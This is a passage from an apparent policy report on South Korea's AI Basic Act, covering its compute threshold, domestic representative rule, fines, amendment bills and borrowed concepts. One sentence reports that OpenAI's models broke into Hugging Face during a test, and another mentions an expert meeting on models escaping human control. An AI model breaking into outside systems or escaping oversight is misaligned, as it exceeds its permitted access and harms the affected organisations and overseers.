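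Switzerland is a rich neighbour of the EU with close ties to it but, unlike Norway, is outside the EEA. CEPA reports that Switzerland has decided to make limited changes to existing laws rather than copy the Act. If OpenAI or Anthropic offered Norwegians a safer model than the Swiss, or released one later in Norway than in Switzerland, that would be evidence that formal adoption matters to developers.

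Countries that adopt the whole Act do not get much more say in how the EU applies it, either. The AI Office takes advice from a panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting in October 2026 on models escaping human control. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists one Norwegian, one Icelander and nobody from Liechtenstein as members, compared with two Canadians.

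## South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea is a middle power, meaning a state other than the United States or China with real economic or diplomatic weight. It has gone further than Canada, Brazil or Peru, because its AI Basic Act is in force, includes duties for the largest models and applies to conduct abroad. Yet the clearest response from a frontier developer in the Act's first ten months was an administrative step, Anthropic's registration of a representative in Korea.

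Korean legislators proposed a comprehensive AI law in 2021, the same year as the European Commission. Between June and November 2024, members of the National Assembly introduced 20 bills, which a subcommittee merged into one text, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. The Assembly passed it that December. It took effect on 22 January 2026, a day after the president signed the enforcement decree that contains most of the law's thresholds, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*.

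Much of the Act promotes the AI industry. In the official English table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), 17 articles cover developing technology and industry, and only six cover companies' duties.

### Labels, high-impact systems and the largest models

The transparency duty affects the most companies. Anyone offering generative or high-impact AI must tell users in advance that the product uses AI, and providers of generative AI must also label its output. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* explains that the form of the label depends on whether the output stays within the service. A chatbot whose answers stay on the screen needs only a notice or a logo. If users can download or share the output, the company must either add a visible or audible mark, or give a notice and embed a machine-readable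 mark. Deepfakes need a label that viewers will clearly recognise, but an invisible watermark is enough for content such as animated cartoons.

Korea's labelling duty began about six months before the EU started enforcing its new transparency requirements in August 2026, so it could have had an effect of its own. But there is no public sign that OpenAI or Google changed its labels for Korean users first.

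High-impact AI is the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk category. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists the areas the Korean category covers, including energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, criminal investigation, hiring, loans, transport, public services and the assessment of schoolchildren. A system in one of these areas counts as high-impact if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights.

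A company must check before launch whether its system qualifies, and it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to decide. If the system qualifies, the company must manage its risks, explain its results as far as is technically possible, protect users, keep a human in charge and document all this. The Act only encourages companies to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but public bodies are supposed to favour products that have had such an assessment.

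The decree excludes systems from the high-impact category if a human takes part in the final decision. As a result, the government said in January that no service in Korea was high-impact, although fully self-driving vehicles might be in future (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

Article 32 matters most to frontier developers because it sets safety duties for the largest models. A developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. According to ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026), these duties apply only if a system meets three conditions: its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP, it uses the most advanced AI technology, and it poses a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

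According to Jie, the government believed in January 2026 that no model in Korea or abroad met all three conditions. It has not publicly placed any model under the duties since. Outsiders can hardly check the government's view, because developers rarely publish how much computation they used, and the conditions about technology and risk require judgement. That view also predates Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

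The condition about risk is also circular, because a developer has to assess a system's risks only if someone has already concluded that they are broad and serious. The EU avoids this by presuming systemic risk once a model passes a compute threshold.

Korean officials described the safety duties as the first in the world for frontier AI. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk had been binding since August 2025, so South Korea could at most be the first individual country to impose such duties.

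All these duties extend to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this may reach further than the EU's AI Act, because a company might be covered even if nobody has put its system on the Korean market. It is hard for a Korean ministry to get answers from a company whose managers and records are in California, so the Act relies on a domestic representative.

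### What Korea borrowed and what it added

Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* places the law in a line of risk-based statutes, after the EU's and Colorado's. This fits the Act's rules for high-impact AI well, but other parts of the Act have different origins.

| Part of the Act | Closest model | What is different in Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter duties in listed sensitive areas | EU | No banned uses; no coverage where a human takes part in the final decision |
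| Labels on AI-generated content | EU | Narrower, with invisible marks allowed for content that is not a deepfake |
| Reach over conduct abroad | EU | Possibly wider, since an effect on the Korean market may be enough |
| Compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP | California | Two further conditions on technology and risk |
| Domestic representative | Earlier Korean laws on telecommunications and privacy | Tests based on sales and users; a flat fine |
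| Support for data centres, start-ups and training data | Korean industrial policy | Takes up more articles than the duties do |

There is unusually direct evidence of borrowing for the compute threshold. In its November 2025 press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the Ministry of Science and ICT cited both the EU's figure of 10²⁵ and California's 10²⁶ and said it had considered regulatory trends abroad. Das and Guha recommend looking for this kind of testimony from drafters. Korean officials compared the two foreign rules and chose California's figure, which covers fewer models, so they did not simply copy the most prestigious text.

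In *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, the lawyer 이 (2026) traces the domestic representative requirement to three older Korean statutes, on information networks, telecommunications and personal data. The requirement can look like a European import because the EU also requires foreign providers to appoint a representative. But Korea had years of experience with how foreign technology companies respond to such a duty before it put one into an AI law.

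### Who must appoint a representative

Article 36 applies to AI companies that have no address or place of business in Korea. Under the final decree, such a company must appoint a representative if it meets any one of four tests:

- total sales of at least 1 trillion won (about $750 million) in the previous year;
- sales of AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $7.5 million) in the previous year;
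- an average of at least one million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year;
- a past fine for defying an order from the ministry to suspend or correct something.

Any large frontier developer easily exceeds the first two thresholds. Companies convert foreign sales into won at the previous year's average exchange rate, so 이 warns that a change in the rate alone can bring a smaller company under the duty.

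The test based on past fines was originally stricter. In the draft that the Ministry of Science and ICT published in November 2025, a company of any size needed a representative once the ministry asked it for data about an incident involving its AI service. If an AI agent from a small foreign developer with 200,000 daily users in Korea damaged a Korean company's systems, the ministry could have triggered the duty under the draft by requesting data about the incident. Under the final decree, the ministry has to issue an order and fine the developer for defying it before the duty applies, and it has no representative to deal with until then.

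The company can appoint a person or a firm with an address in Korea. The representative need not be Korean but should be able to communicate in Korean. The company reports the representative's name, address, phone number and email address to the ministry and publishes them online.

The representative has only three tasks. It submits the results of the safety measures that Article 32 requires, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supports the safety measures for high-impact systems. The third task includes checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. If the representative breaks the law while carrying out these tasks, the Act treats the breach as the developer's own.

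The government had found no model under Article 32 and no high-impact service in Korea, so a representative a developer appointed in 2026 may have had nothing to submit. The labelling rules apply to frontier developers, but handling them is not one of the representative's tasks.

### A fine of 20 million won

The fine for failing to appoint a representative is 20 million won, or about $15,000 at the exchange rate of November 2026. The decree sets the same amount for a first, second or third violation. 이 considers this strict because Korean fines normally start low and rise with repeat violations, so a company cannot count on leniency the first time. For a large developer, though, the flat rate also means that the fine does not increase if it keeps refusing.

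Chris Ciauri, Anthropic's international managing director, said in June 2026 that the company's revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion (Nam, 2026, *Anthropic opens Seoul office to expand ties with Korean AI ecosystem*). If $47 billion is an annual rate, Anthropic takes in the amount of the Korean fine every ten seconds, and the EU's maximum fine for breaking its rules on models, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be $1.4 billion. A company that just meets the Korean law's AI sales threshold would lose at most 0.2% of those sales to the Korean fine.

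The ministry has stronger powers for other breaches. It can inspect a company's premises, demand data and order it to stop a practice. According to the law firm Cooley, it can also order the suspension of a service that threatens safety. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the labelling, safety and high-impact duties as those covered by the investigation powers. The list does not include the duty to appoint a representative, so the fine appears to be the only direct sanction for failing to do so. The fine for defying an order is also small, at no more than 30 million won.

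The ministry has announced a grace period from January 2026 until at least 22 January 2027. During this time it will generally defer both investigations and fines, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Officials have said they may extend the period depending on international standards and market conditions.

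### Who had registered by August 2026

ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (2026) reported that in early August, more than six months after the duty began, Anthropic was the only foreign company that had both appointed a representative and completed its registration. Google had filed an application and was correcting it, and OpenAI had not finished the process. It also reported that the ministry planned to meet the main foreign AI companies before the end of the year to ask why they were late and urge them to register. By early December, no further registrations and no such meeting had been made public.

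People in the industry gave ZDNet Korea two reasons for the delay. The large developers had been discussing the Act with the ministry since before it took effect, so they did not see appointing a formal representative as urgent. Some were also waiting to see whether the law would change. In May, Cho In-chul and other members of the governing Democratic Party introduced a bill that would require companies to choose their Korean subsidiary as representative if they have one, name a responsible person, maintain a permanent line of contact and report any change of representative.

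There may also be a legal reason, since Article 36 covers companies without a place of business in Korea, and several of the largest developers have subsidiaries there. A ministry official argued that the duty depends on who actually runs the service, so a company with a Korean subsidiary may still need a representative if its foreign headquarters runs it. That reading fits the rule's purpose better than its wording, so a developer could cite the wording to contest the duty. The National Information Society Agency, a public body, has commissioned a study to clarify who must appoint a representative and what the job involves.

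The cost of complying is unlikely to be the obstacle, because OpenAI had already appointed a Korean representative under the country's privacy law, which requires large foreign companies to have one. In 2025, the privacy regulator found that 16 of these companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had appointed law firms or other separate entities even though they had Korean subsidiaries. The regulator advised them to appoint the subsidiaries instead, which an amendment to the law now requires.

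With fines suspended, the expected penalty for ignoring Article 36 in 2026 was close to zero, so costs and penalties alone gave developers no reason to register. Anthropic's motive was probably commercial, since a company trying to win large Korean customers has good reason to file a form that pleases the government. Anthropic opened an office in Seoul in June, and Naver, Korea's largest web portal, had recently given Anthropic's coding tool to all of its engineers. At the opening, Ciauri mentioned the Act and said that Anthropic and the Korean government had "a shared philosophy" on safety.

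Anthropic's registration still meets the test of added effect because only Korean law required it. It added a name, an address and a person whose mistakes are legally treated as Anthropic's. There is no evidence that the Act has changed how Anthropic or any other frontier developer trains, tests or releases a model.

### Is the law weak by design?

The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min thinks the government wanted this outcome. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min argued that the ministry had postponed the law's consequences and then narrowed its scope in the draft decree of September 2025. Official documents described the grace period as having the same effect as a regulatory moratorium. The ministry could have added areas to the high-impact list but added none. It set the compute threshold at ten times the EU's. It also exempted companies that use another company's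 AI from taking separate measures if the developer has met its obligations.

Some of this criticism needs updating, because Min expected a grace period of several years and the ministry has so far committed to at least one year. But the test for small companies after an incident became weaker between the November draft and the final decree, which supports the argument.

*One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, also criticized the Act, but as too restrictive. It said the Act's broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers" could misdirect oversight and constrain innovation. This complaint is compatible with the earlier one, because a vague law can make hundreds of Korean companies spend money on legal advice while a $15,000 fine is too small to influence the largest foreign companies.

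Officials do not really deny that the law is mild. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, said it had passed "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going", not because it was perfect. A ministry official told ZDNet Korea that the purpose of the representative was to connect the government with a company's foreign headquarters. On this view, a country that cannot force a developer to change its model can at least make sure the company has someone who responds to the ministry.

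But the ministry already had such a connection. The developers were talking to it before the Act took effect, and according to the industry this was one reason they did not hurry to register. In June 2026, OpenAI also signed a voluntary agreement with Korea's AI Safety Institute to work together on the safety of advanced and high-risk AI, as reported by 박 (2026) in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*. Less than two months later, it had still not completed the registration the law required.

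The Act may have helped indirectly by giving the institute a statutory basis. But it is unlikely to be the main reason for the agreement, because the agreement built on one that OpenAI had signed with the ministry in October 2025, before the Act was in force.

A formal representative would matter more if the ministry placed a model under Article 32. The representative, based in Korea, would then have to submit the developer's safety results, and failing to do so would be the developer's own breach. An informal contact could stop replying without legal consequence. This is a reasonable argument for setting up the system early, though it depends on the largest developers having registered by the time the ministry needs their representatives.

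The ministry would also find it hard to threaten a developer with suspension, because the government has little wish to cut off access to frontier models. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) describes how Korean officials want more access to these models and worried about losing it after a US export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026.

Min expects meaningful oversight to come from the privacy law, which an experienced regulator enforces. This view has some support. In February 2025, almost a year before the AI Basic Act took effect, the privacy regulator announced a suspension of new downloads of DeepSeek's chatbot over possible breaches of the privacy law. Regulators have so far taken no comparable action under the AI Basic Act.

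### Amendment bills and unclear duties

Legislators introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, months after it took effect in January, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). In early August, seven were before the Assembly's science committee and two were open for public comment.

The most important bill for frontier developers is one by Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party, which would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. The government could designate a model without first showing that it met three separate conditions, which would remove the main weakness of Article 32. But the bill would not change the size of the fines, so a developer could still find it cheap to refuse to comply.

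In June, Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party introduced a bill on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It would require companies to define in advance what an agent is allowed to do and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Shortly afterward, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The incident shows why such a rule might be useful, but Korea would have trouble applying it to a test that a developer runs abroad.

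Kim Woo-young, also a Democrat, wants to exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from the labelling duty. Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party would require developers to embed machine-readable marks and make the companies that run the services responsible for visible labels. Another bill would extend the high-impact category to AI that assigns or manages workers. In September, 12 legislators proposed a separate law that would let people demand an explanation or a review of AI decisions in public services (ZDNet Korea, *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의*, 2026).

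The amendments that have taken effect mostly promote the use of AI. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes a set due to take effect on 21 July. These amendments cover how the public sector adopts and buys AI, and add groups such as jobseekers and farmers to the list of people the state should help to use it.

Meanwhile, companies were still unsure what the original Act required. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the government's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, 212 of them about transparency. At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won pointed to a gap in the definition of a covered company, which depends on whether the company "provides" AI. A bank that builds its own loan-screening system could claim that it provides loans, not AI, and therefore doesn't have to tell applicants that a machine assessed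 them.

Kang also found the limits of the high-impact category unclear. The Act mentions loans and hiring, but it is unclear whether it also covers insurance premiums, automated investment or personnel decisions after hiring. It is also unclear whether the exemption for human decisions applies when an employee merely approves a system's score. At the same event, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service said the Act did not adequately divide responsibility between developers and the companies that operate AI, or explain how victims could get compensation. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports both talks.

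Most of these uncertainties affect Korean banks, insurers and employers more than OpenAI or Google. One exception is the question of who is responsible when an agent causes damage. A foreign developer could have to compensate Korean victims, which could cost it far more than any fine in the Act. Jeong nevertheless urged legislators to study the likely effects of new rules before adopting them.

The government is also trying to slow AI legislation. In November, the presidential council on AI strategy adopted a framework that makes the Basic Act the reference point for other ministries' AI laws. Its vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said that members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 AI-related bills, at more than four times the previous Assembly's monthly rate, according to Electronic Times' *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”* (2026).

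### The consumer regulator's own representative rule

A separate Korean rule may soon do more than the AI Basic Act to make OpenAI appoint a Korean representative. From 21 January 2027, the country's e-commerce law, which the Fair Trade Commission enforces, will require large foreign online businesses to have one. *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee, 2026) reports that the commission issued guidelines in November and expects the rule to cover Apple, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI.

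The sales threshold is 1 trillion won a year, as in the AI Basic Act. The user threshold is much lower, at an average of one million Korean users a month rather than a day. The representative will have work from the start, receiving legal notices and handling consumer disputes and the regulator's enquiries.

The Fair Trade Commission has also been firmer than the science ministry. Its grace period lasts three months and does not postpone the deadline for appointing a representative. An official said companies that fail to comply will be investigated immediately. The commission met OpenAI, Alibaba and Temu on 28 October to explain the guidelines. The science ministry had promised to meet foreign AI companies but had not yet done so.

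The commission's deadline is one day before the earliest date the AI Basic Act's grace period could end. If OpenAI appoints a representative for consumer disputes on time but does not complete its AI registration, the most likely reason will be the difference in enforcement, since the two duties cost about the same.

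## Copied concepts: compute thresholds, definitions and risk lists

South Korea's Act contains three concepts that legislators elsewhere also use: a compute threshold that identifies the largest models, a definition of an AI system, and a list of sensitive uses. Critics have found faults in all three. A legislature that copies a concept can inherit its faults and omit whatever limited them in the original law.

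### Where the figure of 10²⁶ came from

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers who trained a model with more computation than that had to tell the federal government and share the results of their safety tests. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold therefore covered no known model when Biden signed the order. Two months later, the EU's negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵, which did cover GPT-4.

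Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the day he returned to office, but states still put its compute threshold into law. California's governor vetoed a bill containing the threshold in 2024 but signed another in September 2025, and New York also adopted the threshold. Shipan and Volden describe city smoking rules whose copies likewise outlasted the original.

When the Ministry of Science and ICT cited California's figure in November 2025, it named the state only in an attachment to its press release. The main text refers to a "U.S." standard, which must also mean California's act because the federal order had been revoked ten months earlier.

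Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* (2025) describes the ministry's drafts of 8 September 2025, which already contained 10²⁶. California's governor signed the act three weeks later, so the ministry probably did not take the number from the final law. The drafters could have taken it from the pending Californian bill, the vetoed one or the revoked federal order. The reference to California in November is good evidence of which rule the ministry wanted people to compare with its own, but weaker evidence of where the number came from.

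| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Further conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | More than 10²⁶ | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ | None; the Commission can also add models below the line | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's frontier AI act (2025) | More than 10²⁶ | Some duties depend on revenue | In force |
| South Korea's decree (2026) | At least 10²⁶ | Most advanced technology; broad and serious risk | In force, but no model publicly placed under it |

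### Estimating the computation

Developers rarely publish their training compute, but anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it processes. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six.

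Training a model with 10¹² parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the American and Korean threshold. Training it on half as many tokens takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below that threshold but six times the EU's.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. By this estimate, its training used less than a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold. A month later, DeepSeek's R1, which is built on V3, caused a sell-off that cut the chipmaker Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion.

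| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (US states, Korea)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Example 2, half the tokens | 10¹² | 10¹³ | 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Example 3, a tenth of the parameters active | 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.7 × 10¹⁰ | 1.48 × 10¹³ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

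The method of measurement can decide borderline cases. According to Baker Botts, the Korean ministry's draft guidelines allowed a theoretical calculation, a statistical estimate or a count from hardware logs. If one of these gave a result 20% lower than the formula's, the first example would drop to 9.6 × 10²⁵, below the Korean threshold.

### What training compute leaves out

Training compute was a better guide to a model's ability in 2023 than it is now, partly because developers have taught models to reason at length before they answer, and this reasoning happens after training. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 10¹² parameters that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 10¹⁷ operations on a single answer, a hundred times as many as for a 500-token reply. A billion of these longer answers would take 10²⁶ operations, as many as the threshold,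 but none of this compute would count towards it.

Compute used to train a model to reason counts toward a training-compute threshold, but this training can produce a better model without a larger total. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5. If so, a regulator that ranked the two by training compute would have examined the weaker model first.

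A developer can also train a small model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that one of the resulting models, with 32 billion parameters, scored higher than OpenAI's o1-mini on an American mathematics contest. If each example had 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold. Alibaba used roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train the underlying model, but the total is still below every threshold in the table of rules.

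The EU anticipated part of this problem. The AI Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data. But a developer that collects answers from another company's model usually cannot know how much computation was used to produce them.

### A total mistaken for a speed

Several accounts of the Korean rule misstate it by a factor of millions because they give a total number of operations as a rate per second. FLOP stands for an operation, whereas FLOPS usually means operations per second, a measure of computer speed. Writers who use "FLOPs" as the plural of FLOP can easily confuse the two. Min gives the Korean threshold as 10²⁶ operations per second, as does *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a Stimson Center paper. Asia Business Daily spelled out the unit as a rate per second, then described it as the total amount of calculation during training. The mistake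 predates the Korean law. In 2024, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* made it about Biden's order.

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act concerns the "cumulative" computation used for learning, according to the translation in the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025), so the threshold must be a total rather than a speed. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) correctly describes it as a total. The ministry's English press release gives the figure "per second" in the main text but as a total in the attachment. The English reads like machine translation, so this may be a translation error.

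A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips illustrates the size of the error. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training uses perhaps 40% of that capacity, so the whole site performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. At that rate, it reaches a total of 10²⁶ operations after 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. To reach a speed of 10²⁶ operations per second, a developer would need 2.5 million such data centres, with about 30 chips for every person on Earth.

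Biden's order may have added to the confusion because it also set a threshold for computing clusters that was a speed, 10²⁰ operations per second. None of the four rules in the table contains the mistake, so it has spread through commentary rather than legislation. It still matters to anyone judging the Korean law from abroad, because if the law's threshold is read as a speed, no developer could ever come under Article 32.

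### Thresholds as a first filter

ITIF wants Korea to drop the compute threshold because computation does not reliably predict risk. It proposes that Korea's AI Safety Institute test systems after release, in the sectors where they could do most harm. Supporters of thresholds largely accept this criticism. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training compute as a "very imperfect proxy for risk", further removed from risk than a model's capabilities, which are also an imperfect guide.

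Compute thresholds are useful mainly because they are easy to apply and work early. A developer knows roughly how much computation a model will take before training starts, so a regulator can learn of the model before it exists. Applying a threshold doesn't require testing the model or agreeing on what counts as dangerous. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, but by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted just over 30 trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, few enough that even a small agency could read their safety documents. ITIF's proposal would still need a filter, because the institute would have to choose which systems to test.

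*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use a compute threshold to pick out models for closer scrutiny, then use other evidence to decide which precautions those models need. It also reports computer scientist Sara Hooker's objection that any such threshold may soon be obsolete. DeepSeek's models support her objection, but they do not show that regulators would have done better without a threshold.

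A law can correct for a crude compute threshold by letting officials add models that fall below it and exempt models above it that do not belong there. The EU's AI Act allows both. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities or number of users, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

South Korea copied the compute threshold but not the power to add models that fall below it. Its rule can therefore miss risky models trained with less compute, a known weakness of compute thresholds. Korea introduced a second weakness by adding two conditions, on technology and risk, that can only exclude models above the threshold. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, well above Korea's threshold. If that is right, the government's view in January 2026 that no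 model qualified must have rested on the added conditions.

A shared compute threshold adds almost no work for developers. Any company that sells a large model in the EU already has to estimate its training compute, because it must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP. It can use the same estimate to check whether the model meets South Korea's threshold.

### The OECD's definition of an AI system

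The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, published a definition of an AI system in 2019 and revised it in November 2023. The revised version defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Under this definition, systems differ in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

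The EU's AI Act defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD, and so does the AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. Laws in Colorado and California and a bill in Brazil use close variants. South Korea, Canada and Norway are members of the OECD, which works by consensus, so they had a say in the text before the EU adopted it, and smaller jurisdictions were not simply following Brussels.

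South Korea's definition seems to combine the OECD's 2019 and 2023 versions. CSET's translation includes inference and adaptability, which the OECD added in 2023. But its examples of outputs are predictions, recommendations and decisions, as in 2019, without the "content" that the OECD added after ChatGPT. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* translates the passage independently and lists the same three, so the Act itself omits "content". This has little practical effect because the list is only illustrative and the Act defines generative AI separately.

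ITIF objects that the Korean definition is too broad, too vague and too unstable. Ordinary software also makes predictions and recommendations, so a statistical model in a spreadsheet might count as AI. Terms such as "autonomy" and "adaptability" have no clear technical meaning. The OECD's wording is also vague, since "varying levels of autonomy" hardly excludes anything. Korea's wording is slightly less clear because it defines an AI system as an "AI-based" system and AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities, so a reader has to decide whether software such as a spreadsheet implements an ability like judgement.

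The EU ran into the same difficulty. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the Act's definition, under which basic data processing and simple forecasts based on averages normally fall outside it. A country that copies the definition does not adopt the guidelines with it, so its courts may interpret the definition differently.

ITIF's alternative shows how hard it is to write a better definition. It would limit the term to systems that use machine learning and work with "parameters unknown to the provider or user". Read literally, this could exclude frontier models from their developers' point of view, because OpenAI has every parameter of its models on file, even though it lacks a good understanding of what those parameters do. The proposal could also exempt a simple loan-scoring formula whose coefficients the bank knows, even if the formula discriminates.

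The vagueness of the definition makes no difference to frontier developers, because their models are AI systems under any definition. It affects companies with older and simpler software, which may have to pay a lawyer to find out whether a law applies to them.

A shared definition spares companies from classifying each product again in every country. It also makes incident statistics easier to compare and lets a regulator in one country use another's findings. These benefits shrink if other terms differ. Cooley points out that Korea's two categories, companies that develop AI and companies that use it in their products, do not match the EU's "provider" and "deployer". A company that knows its role under EU law still has to work out its role in Korea.

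### High-risk lists and the Brussels side effect

The list of high-risk uses may have a more serious fault. Almada and Radu (2024) argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the EU's approach protects fundamental rights poorly and could spread this weakness to countries that copy it. They trace the weakness to the EU's limited powers, since it can legislate only where its member states have given it authority. The aim of protecting fundamental rights does not provide that authority by itself. The EU's institutions therefore relied on their power to regulate the single market, and modelled the Act on the laws that keep dangerous toys and machines off the market.

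Product safety law treats risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works for a toy that might choke a child but less well for rights, partly because many small intrusions can add up to a large one. Suppose a recruitment tool marks down applicants over 50 by 2%. No single rejection looks serious, but if most employers in a city use the tool, older applicants may find little work there. An assessment of one product for one employer could easily overlook this.

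Almada and Radu also worry about who interprets the rules. The requirements for high-risk systems are abstract, so in practice developers decide how to turn them into software, with the help of technical standards. Private bodies write these standards, mostly in technical discussions that are closed to the public. Engineers and company representatives may then settle questions about discrimination that a court or parliament would normally decide.

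The side effect could occur if companies and their customers assume that a product which meets the EU's standard is safe for people's rights, and stop looking for other harms. It could also occur if foreign legislatures copy the design. Almada and Radu think copying is less likely, since most countries' powers are not limited in the way the EU's are and they can legislate on rights directly. But a government short of technical staff may still rely on the EU's work and copy the gaps along with the text.

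Their article appeared in February 2024, before the EU adopted the Act. The final Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems, and requires public bodies and some companies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system. These provisions weaken the criticism but don't address the point about standards.

South Korea is a test of the argument because its National Assembly was free to write a law based on rights. The Future of Privacy Forum compares Korea's risk list with the EU's. Korea's list explicitly includes drinking water and nuclear materials. It lacks the EU's categories for migration and border control and for courts and elections, though its item on decisions by public bodies may cover some of the same uses. The EU treats biometric data as a separate area, while Korea includes only its analysis for criminal investigations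 and arrests. The Korean list therefore places more emphasis on physical safety than the EU's does.

The EU's limited powers cannot explain these omissions, which more likely reflect the ministry's stated preference for promoting the industry over regulating it. The law does give individuals some protection. According to DLA Piper, people affected by an AI system can ask for an explanation of its results, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible.

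Korea may also have borrowed from Canada. NYCU, a university in Taiwan, finds that the Korean law resembles Canada's failed Bill C-27 as well as the EU's Act, including in its definition of a "high-impact" system. The EU uses "high-risk" instead, which suggests that the Korean term may have come from Canada. If it did, the bill has had more influence on the wording of AI law than on any developer.

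The lawyer 이근우 (2026) at least partly answers Kang Ji-won's question about employees who merely approve a system's score. The column *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* points out that how much a person really intervenes matters under the ministry's guidelines, so approving a ranking would probably not exempt an employer. An approval button might even count against the employer, as evidence that the human check was a formality.

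### What became of Colorado's version

Colorado's law of May 2024 used the EU's term "high-risk" but attached a different kind of duty to it. The law covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and the companies using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A person who was turned down could correct wrong data and appeal, to a human where possible. Brazil's bill likewise combines a European list with rights to contest a decision. Legislators can therefore copy the list and still fix the fault that Almada and Radu describe.

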